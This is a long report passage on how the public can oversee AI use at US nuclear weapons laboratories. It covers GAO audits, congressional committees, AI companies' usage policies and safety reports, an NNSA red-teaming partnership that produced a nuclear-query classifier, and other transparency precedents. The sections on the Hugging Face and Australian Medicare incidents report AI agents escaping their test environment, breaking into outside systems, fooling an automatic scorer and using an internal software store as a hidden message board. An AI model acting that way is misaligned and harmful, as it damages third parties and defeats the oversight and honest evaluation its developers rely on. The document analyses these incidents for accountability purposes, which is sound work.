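GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (February 2026) shows how much an auditor can say publicly about the weapons program. It covers 28 construction projects that NNSA expects to cost at least $100 million each and more than $30 billion in total. Sixteen of them had an approved budget and schedule. By June 2025, the combined cost overruns of those 16 had reached $4.8 billion, up from $2.1 billion in 2023, and their combined delays had grown from nine years to 30.

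GAO also reported that two buildings for processing uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee accounted for about 80 percent of the overruns. Seven other projects had exceeded, or were expected to exceed, their original budgets by more than 20 percent. GAO attributed the problems to weak project management by operating contractors, poor work by suppliers and higher prices. Its report included a summary of every project.

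GAO could be this precise because it could measure each of the 16 projects against a cost and completion date that NNSA had approved. NNSA has published no budget, expected benefits or acceptable error rate for the model on Venado. The license is also unlikely to cost $100 million, so even if GAO counted software as a major project, this series would probably not cover it.

Publicity has not solved the construction problems. As of December 2025, NNSA had not fully addressed eight of GAO's 21 recommendations on managing these projects. According to Breaking Defense, one of the eight dates from 2020 and calls for a single master schedule covering plutonium production. But anyone can see that NNSA has not fully addressed the recommendations, and can ask a member of Congress why.

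### What GAO has written about AI at NNSA

GAO's July 2026 report on science facilities covers AI in more detail than its summary suggests, though it does not discuss commercial models. It describes the *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, which NNSA's computing office issued in March 2024, ten months before Los Alamos announced its partnership with OpenAI. The strategy's four focus areas are the use of AI in nuclear security work, basic research on machine learning, data infrastructure and workforce training. None of these headings mentions testing or monitoring, although the strategy itself may cover both.

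GAO also wrote that it was unclear how much the Genesis Mission would change NNSA's priorities for supercomputing facilities. The auditors were examining an internal NNSA plan from July 2024, before both Genesis and the OpenAI partnership, and NNSA had not updated it.

NNSA's internal plan listed 46 investments in science facilities, but only 19 of them appeared in its public plan, the *Enterprise Blueprint*. GAO published a table of all 46 in an appendix. The facilities missing from the blueprint include a proposed center at Sandia, roughly estimated to cost $200 million to $360 million, that would use AI to analyze large volumes of data on weapons systems. They also include a new building for Los Alamos's supercomputers, which laboratory staff provisionally estimated would cost $500 million to $680 million.

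OpenAI's model arrived at Los Alamos during the audit, which ran from October 2024 to July 2026. The auditors visited facilities there and at Sandia, but the committee had asked them about buildings, staff and equipment. The report is therefore not evidence that they examined the model and found nothing wrong.

GAO recommended that NNSA regularly update its assessment of the facilities it needs. NNSA replied in August that it would set up a process for doing so by the end of 2026, according to GAO's page on the report. Regular updates could show how quickly AI is changing the laboratories' plans, but only if GAO or NNSA publishes them.

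The Energy Department's list also includes two older GAO reports. One examined how agencies across the government, including the department, carried out their AI duties, such as compiling the inventory that leaves out classified computers. The other examined how NNSA buys supercomputers like Venado. An audit of frontier models could draw on GAO's experience with both subjects.

AI does not seem to be among GAO's most urgent concerns at the Energy Department. In GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 2 letter to the energy secretary, Brown highlighted nuclear modernization, environmental cleanup and energy security. The department had 270 open GAO recommendations at the time, 24 of which GAO considered priorities. Brown mentioned cybersecurity only as a government-wide problem that also affects the department.

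### The cybersecurity review

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) came closer to examining the computers on which frontier models now run. Auditors checked whether NNSA and its contractors followed six basic practices for managing risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring threats continuously. On conventional computer systems, which include those used to design weapons, NNSA had fully adopted four of the practices and its contractors three. Neither had a complete strategy for continuous monitoring. Three of seven contractors also denied having a duty to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

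NNSA had done worse with manufacturing equipment, where it had not fully adopted any of the practices. GAO's follow-up, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), found that the agency was still trying to inventory the digital systems in its production equipment and in the weapons.

The auditors also gave the example of a 2021 ransomware attack on Sol Oriens, a small research company that worked for an NNSA contractor. The attack led to the public posting of invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects, according to The Record's *US nuclear security administration criticized by watchdog over cybersecurity failures*. An AI company that supplied a laboratory could hold similar documents, even if it never saw a classified prompt.

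NNSA agreed with GAO's nine recommendations. Within three months it had issued guidance telling contractors that they were responsible for checking their subcontractors' compliance. It also tied this duty to the yearly performance evaluations that help set contractors' fees.

The rest took much longer. At the start of 2025, GAO still listed six of the nine recommendations as open, and all six depended on the same revised NNSA directive. NNSA had first promised the directive for April 2023, then October 2023, then the end of 2024. One of the six was a requirement for outside experts to validate the security measures of contractors and subcontractors.

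NNSA has probably finished the work since. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the Energy Department had issued a revised cybersecurity policy, which may be the directive. The 2022 audit also does not appear on the department's list of recommendations that GAO considered open on October 1, 2025. Neither document confirms that GAO closed all nine recommendations, but together they suggest that Triad can no longer easily argue that an AI supplier's security is not its responsibility.

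### The committees and the stockpile plan

GAO addressed its July 2026 report to the leaders of the four congressional panels with the most influence over NNSA. The Senate and House Armed Services Committees write the yearly defense authorization act, which sets policy for the nuclear weapons program and authorizes its spending. The Energy and Water subcommittees of the two Appropriations Committees decide how much money the program gets. The leadership of all four panels may change when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

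Members often join these panels because they represent places that depend on the program. Chuck Fleischmann, who chaired the House Energy and Water subcommittee in July 2026, represents the district that includes Y-12. A local member tends to know a site well and has good reason to ask how it is doing, but has less reason to cut its funding or publicize its failures.

NNSA tells the committees about the nuclear weapons program mainly through the *Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan*. By law, it sends a detailed version in odd-numbered years and a summary in even-numbered years. Both must be unclassified, but either can come with a classified annex. Both are due in March, but NNSA released the fiscal 2024 plan in November 2023 and the fiscal 2025 summary in September 2024.

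GAO's account of the fiscal 2025 summary and other NNSA documents suggests that the public text covers AI only broadly. Congress required the plan long before frontier models existed, with warheads, facilities and budgets in mind. NNSA could use an annex to describe the models on its classified computers, the tests they passed and the mistakes they made, but the public would not know whether it had done so.

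NNSA must also send Congress a five-year spending forecast with each budget, but the cost of AI may be hard to find in it. GAO has reported that Congress and NNSA have had trouble understanding the total cost of NNSA's programs because the operating contractors track their costs in different ways. For example, one laboratory might record a model license as computing and another might record it as research.

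In March 2025 GAO found that NNSA "does not clearly communicate" to Congress what it needs to deal with risks to its industrial base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO recommended NNSA improve ‘decentralized’ reporting on risks to industrial base* (2025). NNSA's acting administrator accepted GAO's recommendations. The industrial base includes the stockpile's supply chain. If scientists have come to depend on a single company's model, as Grider's comments to Vox suggest, that company is arguably part of the supply chain.

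### Launch decisions and laboratory research

Congress has addressed AI more explicitly in the use of nuclear weapons than in their design. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2023, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to bar federal funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

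Rules like these cover nuclear command and control, the systems for ordering a launch. Venado has no known connection to those systems. A scientist could use o3 to study old plutonium without breaking a rule that a human must control every launch, even if nobody had ever tested the model's answers.

One phrase in the 2025 policy, about the functioning of weapon systems, might apply to the laboratories because it could cover a flaw that an AI model introduced into a warhead component. But a statement of policy does not by itself require anyone to look for such a flaw or report it.

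The act for fiscal 2026 went further on AI in general, directing the Defense Department to create a team to develop a common way to assess AI models and a committee to consider the longer-term effects of advanced AI. Those duties fall on the defense secretary, while the weapons laboratories answer to the energy secretary. NNSA could adopt the Pentagon's assessment methods, but these provisions do not require it to.

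This division can mislead outside observers. A lawmaker who asks whether AI is involved in nuclear weapons may get a sincere assurance that humans will always make the decision to launch. To learn about the laboratories' use of AI, the lawmaker would have to ask narrower questions, such as which models can read Restricted Data, who tested them and what happens when one is wrong.

A committee can ask such a question at a hearing, and witnesses often answer later in writing, as part of the questions for the record. The committee can also write to NNSA or a contractor, although Trump's November 2026 order requires contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests. Because GAO belongs to the legislative branch, a contractor might also notify the White House of an auditor's request. Brown noted in the July letter that Congress can withhold money from an agency that does not act on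 GAO's recommendations. Congress could also withhold money from an agency that refused to answer.

### Oversight behind closed doors

Much of what the committees could learn about Venado would be classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2011) notes that Congress can have difficulty getting such information from the executive branch. Each chamber has its own security manual, with rules on how to store secrets and which staff may see them.

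Members of Congress who learn something troubling in a classified briefing have few good ways to act on it in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He could not disclose the interpretation, and most people learned of it only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

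The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But a member's own chamber can still punish them for disclosing secrets, and agencies may become less willing to share secrets with that member.

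A member could instead argue that the information should not be classified. GAO's *National Security*, which examined the Defense and State Departments, found that members can use some of the existing procedures for such challenges. A person with authorized access submits a written challenge. If the agency refuses it, the person can appeal within the agency and then to an interagency panel. The panel's decision is final unless the agency's head appeals to the president, according to GAO. Challenges to Restricted Data, which includes warhead design, follow the Energy Department's own procedure. A member might therefore use the panel to seek the release of the number of people with accounts on Venado, but not a fact about warhead design.

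The argument for keeping this oversight secret is strong. A cleared committee aide could read the conversation in which a model misjudged a component, look at the scientist's correction and ask why nobody caught the mistake sooner. A public report could say only that an analysis contained an error. Laboratory staff may also be more candid in a secure room, where they do not have to worry that an admission will help a foreign government or end up in a headline. And a committee that hears something alarming can restrict the program's funding, which members of the public cannot do.

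This argument is probably right about judging a particular use of a model in weapons work. But it depends on someone on the committee asking questions, and the public cannot check whether anyone does. Committee aides have to follow warhead programs, plutonium production and the construction overruns as well as AI, and few of them are likely to know how to evaluate a language model. The outside researchers who do know how cannot attend the briefing or read the transcript.

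Secret and public oversight can also support each other. GAO's cybersecurity auditors examined internal documents from NNSA and its contractors, then published how many of the six practices each had adopted on systems that include those used to design weapons. A committee could ask the auditors to do the same for AI and to give the committee the details in a classified report.

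## What the AI companies report about government use and incidents

A company that makes a frontier model can publish information about it without waiting for a committee or an auditor, as long as it leaves out classified information and keeps to its contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do, and reports on how they tested new models. These documents are mostly about products anyone can buy and contain much less about classified networks.

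### Usage policies and their exceptions

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. The October 2025 version forbids customers from using OpenAI's models to develop weapons, including nuclear weapons. It also forbids national security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval", which implies that OpenAI can approve some. The weapons rule has no such qualification, so read literally, it would prohibit a scientist at Los Alamos from using o3 to redesign part of a warhead.

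OpenAI presumably dealt with this in its agreement for Los Alamos, since a negotiated contract usually overrides a general policy. The approval its policy refers to may be the review of use cases that it promised there. But OpenAI mentioned neither the policy nor an exception to it in its December 2025 account of its work with the laboratories. It did write that follow-on agreements would govern future projects with the Energy Department, so any limits on weapons work are more likely to be in those agreements than on its website.

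Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been more explicit. Its policy also prohibits designing weapons, but since 2024 a separate public page has said that the company may loosen some rules for selected government agencies. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and says the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance still apply. It does not name the agencies.

In February 2025, Google revised its published principles to remove a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its policy on generative AI prohibits dangerous uses but allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. xAI's policy prohibits developing weapons of mass destruction. Neither policy makes clear how a government laboratory that lawfully maintains nuclear weapons would be allowed to use the company's AI.

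### Safety reports and government versions

When these companies release a major model, they usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card. It describes what the model can do, which requests it refuses and how it behaved in tests.

The public version of a model may differ from the one on a classified network. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. It said these models refuse less when users give them classified material and went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it did not include the results in the announcement. xAI offered custom models for national security a month later, and the Pentagon contracts mention "OpenAI Mission Models". If OpenAI made a similar change to the copy of o3 on Venado, its published results on refusals no longer apply there, though its results on how often o3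 makes things up would probably still be useful.

OpenAI also wrote in its December 2024 safety report on o1 that it had tested the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons using only unclassified information, and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Energy Department. Less than two months later, Los Alamos announced its plans for Venado. If the department carried out such an assessment first, it has not published one.

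Some AI companies publish transparency reports, but the "government requests" in them are mostly demands from police and courts for user data, not records of how officials use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic report separately on accounts they have banned for misuse. Those reports cover only services the companies can monitor, which presumably excludes Venado.

### Anthropic's work with NNSA

NNSA has also worked with Anthropic to stop members of the public from using a chatbot to help build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic began this partnership in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous information out of it. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

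Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The company generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It used artificial prompts to protect users' privacy. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

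In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Since there were no false alarms, the 3.8 percent of labels that were wrong must all have been for weapons queries that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the weapons queries, so weapons queries must have made up about 73 percent of the test.

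If there were 300 prompts, roughly 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3 or 4 percent. In real use, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or just curious, so even a 1 percent rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Anthropic found false alarms once it applied the classifier to a share of real Claude traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations as a group, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were asking dangerous questions without knowing it was running. The company did not disclose any counts for real use or the share of traffic it monitored.

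NNSA's role makes these figures more credible than a company's usual claims about itself, because the agency knows the subject and does not sell a chatbot. But outsiders cannot repeat the test, because Anthropic did not publish the list of signs or the prompts, though it offered to share them with other AI developers. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of the red teaming either, and that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore may not know exactly what NNSA got Claude to reveal.

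Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions weapons designers using Claude as part of the partnership. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim as finding ways to "safely deploy Claude in top secret environments", which could suggest using it for weapons research, but Anthropic wrote only that NNSA had tested Claude in a secure environment for proliferation risks. On Venado, the partnership's classifier would presumably flag much of the legitimate work. Still, the partnership shows that NNSA can let a company publish error rates for a nuclear safeguard while the details behind them stay secret.

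### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when AI agents running on them escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Outsiders could then compare evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack on July 29, which Fortune (2026) said provided supporting evidence. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a 91-page report with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than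 Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents.

OpenAI disclosed some embarrassing facts that Hugging Face could not have known. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same kind of test. Staff found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

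METR and Redwood found that most of the agents had attacked to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This changed the public understanding of the attack, because press accounts had described the agents as looking for the test answers, which they had already worked out how to produce. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the investigators learned the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts, which included their step-by-step reasoning. Hugging Face had no access to that reasoning.

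The investigation was limited in scope and access. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of METR's report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked almost entirely at events from July 7 to 13, though agents had been misusing the software store since May. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its plans for fixing the problems. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

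OpenAI could redact the METR report too, although METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions except in cases it noted. Redwood and METR took no payment. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

So the public has good evidence of how the agents got into Hugging Face and why, but has to rely largely on OpenAI to learn how its staff handled the alerts and whether its fixes work.

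### The Australian Medicare portal

Nobody outside OpenAI noticed an earlier break-in. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had noted the breach internally by August 12, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, and staff saw the message the next day, 12 weeks after the breach and about four weeks after OpenAI had noted it.

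Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that waiting was a mistake and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

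Australians know this much because their government was the victim and had good reason to complain. Its ministers spoke publicly, a committee questioned OpenAI, and officials' emails and texts about the breach became public in November. If something went wrong on Venado, by contrast, the US government would be both the machine's operator and the one deciding what to keep secret about it.

### What would be different on a classified network

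An agent on a classified network would have no route to the internet, a safety advantage that would prevent it from breaking into Hugging Face or Medicare. But it might open files that its user had no need to know about, or damage another team's simulation results. The harm would then fall on another part of the weapons program. Staff there could complain to NNSA or to the inspector general's hotline, but they could not publish a technical account with code, as Hugging Face did.

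Investigators would also need logs that help explain why a model acted as it did. Operators of classified computers normally record who uses them and which files those users open, but NNSA has not disclosed whether Venado stores whole conversations or the model's reasoning. An access log might show that a model had opened a forbidden file, but not why. METR could explain why the agents acted as they did only because OpenAI had kept their reasoning.

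OpenAI would have difficulty finding the problem itself. It told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, it is using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. The search presumably cannot cover data held on Venado, so the laboratory would have to notice a problem and then decide whether to call in OpenAI's cleared employees or outside investigators like METR's.

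Los Alamos can at least learn from incidents elsewhere. Forlini reports that OpenAI found its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. The laboratory would want to know this before it runs agents on Mission, its next classified supercomputer, because weapons research includes many problems that may have no solution. OpenAI's other customers are less certain to learn from incidents at Los Alamos. If a weapons scientist found a serious flaw in o3, the best example of it might be classified, and other customers might never hear about it.

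### State laws on frontier AI

The Australian government is considering making companies report AI-related security incidents. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting, audits or both.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with no exception for classified networks, so a company that substantially modified a model for a weapons laboratory might have to publish a report on it. OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos before the law took effect.

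The law gives companies several ways to avoid disclosing much. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which presumably includes maintaining warheads. Companies may redact their public reports to protect national security. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so NNSA could probably use a secrecy clause to override some of the law's requirements.

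The definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. The attack might qualify under another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. If a colleague caught a model's mistake in a plutonium study in time, the mistake would be even less likely to count. Even if an incident were reported, the public would not see the report, because the state exempts these reports from records requests and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary.

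New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's closely, so it probably treats federal activity similarly. Illinois goes further on outside audits. An auditor might be able to check whether a company followed its own procedures before delivering a model to the government. But a state cannot require anyone to hand over Restricted Data, and an auditor without a clearance could not examine what happened after delivery.

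These laws also place their duties on developers. NNSA and Triad, which runs Los Alamos, use a frontier model but did not develop it, so they would not have to report incidents. OpenAI would have to report an incident on Venado only if it found out about it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the voluntary accord, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

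The accord covers models "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That could include deployment on a classified network, but none of the quoted passages mentions government customers or secret work. The accord's list of dangers includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking, but not nuclear weapons.

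Even if a company applied the accord to its classified work, outsiders might learn nothing from it. The auditors report to the board committee, and the quoted commitments do not include publishing their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so one company's clean audit may not be comparable to another's.

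Two executives whose companies sell security and storage products to federal agencies identified gaps in the accord. Gary Barlet of Illumio wanted more attention to what happens once a model is running inside an agency, including which data it can reach. Bill Wright of Everpure said auditors need records of how models changed and "what they did once deployed", according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. Both have a commercial interest in these gaps, but the gaps do matter for Venado, because an auditor who sees only OpenAI's own records would miss most of what o3 does at Los Alamos.

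In June, Trump ordered a separate, voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before their public release. On September 9, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged him to publish the framework for these reviews. Publishing it would help researchers judge the government's tests of commercial models, though not necessarily any tests of versions altered for classified use.

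A new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its name reflects an executive order, signed the same day as the accord, that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most documents. Anyone searching NNSA's newer records for frontier models will need to try both terms.

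## Earlier public reporting on secret programs

AI companies can report little about what happens on a classified network. Officials and scientists with access to other programs' secrets, including some who work inside the nuclear weapons complex, have reported to the public for years.

### Safety inspectors at the weapons sites

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 out of concern about how well the Energy Department was protecting workers and the public at its nuclear weapons sites. The board advises the energy secretary but is independent of the department. By law it has five members, who are nuclear safety experts appointed by the president, and a technical staff supports them. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes it as the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites.

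According to Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the board keeps resident inspectors at five sites, where they watch hazardous work, and the Department of Energy gives it more than 3,000 documents a year. Staff write weekly or monthly reports on what they see. The board publishes these reports on its website, along with its letters to the department and its members' votes.

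The Los Alamos report for the week of June 8, 2020, describes an accident in PF-4, the laboratory's plutonium building. A worker was weighing and packaging plutonium-238 oxide powder in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, when one of the gloves failed. The powder contaminated the worker's skin and hair, and the laboratory checked 15 people for exposure. The inspectors could name the building, the material and the task because describing the accident did not reveal how a weapon works.

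The board's reports include events this small, which press releases seldom cover, so residents and journalists in New Mexico can notice when similar accidents keep happening. The board also writes longer reviews, such as the report on safety at PF-4 that it sent the department in October 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

The board cannot fine a contractor or shut down a building, and the department does not have to follow its recommendations, as ExchangeMonitor notes. The energy secretary must, however, publicly accept or reject a formal recommendation.

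In May 2018 the Department of Energy tried to narrow what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could see. The department's Order 140.1 defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which cast doubt on the board's authority over dangers to workers. The order also exempted facilities the department considered less hazardous from the board's oversight, and it let officials withhold drafts and other documents they were still discussing. The department said it wanted clearer roles and more consistent communication. The board replied that the order conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act, and it held public hearings to make its case.

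Congress largely sided with the board and strengthened its right of access in December 2019. The legal description of the board's mission, which Sosson quotes, now expressly includes the safety of employees and contractors. The department replaced the order in 2020. The board won partly because it could argue in public about what it was not allowed to see. An inspector who reported only to the energy secretary would have found it harder to win.

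The board later lost its quorum, the three members it needs to make formal decisions, when Joyce Connery retired in January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Another member's term ended that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027. DNFSB's *Press Releases* listed no new member as of April 2026.

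The inspectors have kept working, and before he left, the acting chairman gave senior staff the power to demand reports from the department, according to ExchangeMonitor. But after a year without a quorum, the board can offer little more than nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The secretary does not have to answer that advice in public. People can still learn about a problem from the weekly reports, but the board has lost its main way of making the department respond.

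The board's authority probably doesn't cover Venado, which is a computing center, because it is limited to facilities that produce or use nuclear material for defense and some waste storage. But if Los Alamos used a frontier model to write safety procedures for PF-4, the inspectors could reasonably ask how staff had checked them.

### Counting secret surveillance

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, has published statistics about their surveillance since June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's leaks. Congress later made many of the figures mandatory.

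ODNI's latest *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025 under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, about 20 percent more than in 2024. Section 702 lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. ODNI does not name the targets or describe how the agencies collect their messages.

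The figure is useful because ODNI explains how the agencies count. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power that uses a phone number, email address or similar identifier. The agencies count each identifier as a separate target until they learn that the same person uses several. This rule may make the total too high, but it makes an undercount less likely.

The rules for counting searches are more complicated. Agency staff can search the collected messages for information about Americans, and ODNI publishes the number of search terms they use:

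- The CIA counts an email address once a year, however many times its staff search for it.
- The National Security Agency counts every address it has approved for searching the content of messages, including those nobody goes on to use.
- The FBI sometimes runs many searches as a batch. If one of 50 searches in a batch concerns an American, it counts all 50.

ODNI illustrates these rules with invented people and addresses, so readers can follow them without seeing a real case. It also warns that the number of search terms can exceed the number of people, since one American might account for ten terms.

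Some of the published figures have been upper limits. The edition for 2021 put the FBI's searches for Americans at "fewer than 3,394,053". The figure alarmed many members of Congress, although more than half of the searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers. The next edition removed duplicates and lowered the figure to just under three million. For the year ending in November 2025 it was 7,413, a drop that ODNI attributes largely to tighter controls and more caution among FBI staff. The high early figure probably helped bring about those controls.

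Companies have to be vaguer. Under a 2015 law, a company that receives secret surveillance orders may publish the number only in ranges, such as 0 to 499. Twitter sued to publish more exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023. Ranges protect small numbers, but readers can't tell whether a company in the lowest range received no orders or several hundred.

The public cannot check ODNI's totals, but several bodies with access to classified information oversee the surveillance they summarize. The Justice Department must audit every FBI search for information about an American within 180 days. The agencies must report each violation they identify to Congress and to a special court of eleven federal judges, which can restrict the program. Some of the court's decisions become public. In February 2025, the court refused to approve a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because two agencies'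 rules did not protect Americans well enough. It approved a revised plan in April, and ODNI published both opinions that August.

Critics say the statistics leave out the most important number, which is how many Americans have had their messages collected. The targets are foreigners, but anyone who writes to them can end up in the data. Senator Ron Wyden began asking for an estimate in 2011. In 2017 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that producing one was not feasible. The agencies have argued that they would have to invade more people's privacy to work out who is American.

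The number of targets also doesn't measure how much the agencies collect, because a target can be one person with a phone or an entire foreign government. ODNI could publish an accurate total every year and still leave the public knowing little about how the program affects Americans.

### The number of warheads

The United States kept the current size of its nuclear stockpile secret until 2010, when the Obama administration announced that the stockpile had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. The number was classified as Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense Departments had to agree to release it.

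Since then, disclosure has depended on the administration in office. In March 2018 the Trump administration released the 2017 stockpile total of 3,822 weapons after a request from a nonprofit research group, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified*. It then refused to update the figure. The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021, saying this would help control the spread of nuclear weapons, according to City A.M.'s *Biden administration reveals the US has 3,750 nuclear weapons*. It turned down the federation's requests in 2023 and February 2024, but in July 2024 it announced a total of 3,748 as of September 2023, which appears to be the most recent official count.

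The government has explained its refusals poorly. Gizmodo reports that in 2023 the Energy Department told the Federation of American Scientists that it did not believe disclosure was "in the best interest of the United States", and that the department repeated this the following February. People who favor secrecy usually argue that Russia and China do not publish their totals and that uncertainty makes an enemy's planning harder. The federation (2024) disagreed in a letter to the administration, arguing that when countries have to guess, they assume the worst and build more weapons. It also wrote that voters need the US total to judge their government.

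The case for secrecy looks weak here, because the same administration refused to release the number in February and published it in July. It is hard to see what could have made it safe to publish in those five months, so the choice seems to have been political.

Officials and outside researchers agree on what the stockpile number covers. It includes active and inactive warheads but not retired ones waiting for NNSA to dismantle them, as The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* explains. The total can therefore fall in a year when NNSA dismantles very few warheads.

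In a July 2024 release, NNSA disclosed that it had dismantled only 69 warheads in 2023, the fewest since 1994, compared with 354 in 2017. In 2021, the federation had warned in *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* that clearing the backlog would take more than a decade at 184 a year. From these few figures, outsiders could tell that dismantlement had slowed, without learning where any warhead was or how it worked.

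Nobody outside the government can count the warheads, so the Federation of American Scientists estimates their number from budgets, treaties and other public documents. Before the 2024 release, it had estimated a stockpile of about 3,700, very close to the official total. The federation's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the first version of NNSA's release included a graph that was wrong for 2012 to 2023. NNSA later corrected it.

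### JASON and the aging of plutonium

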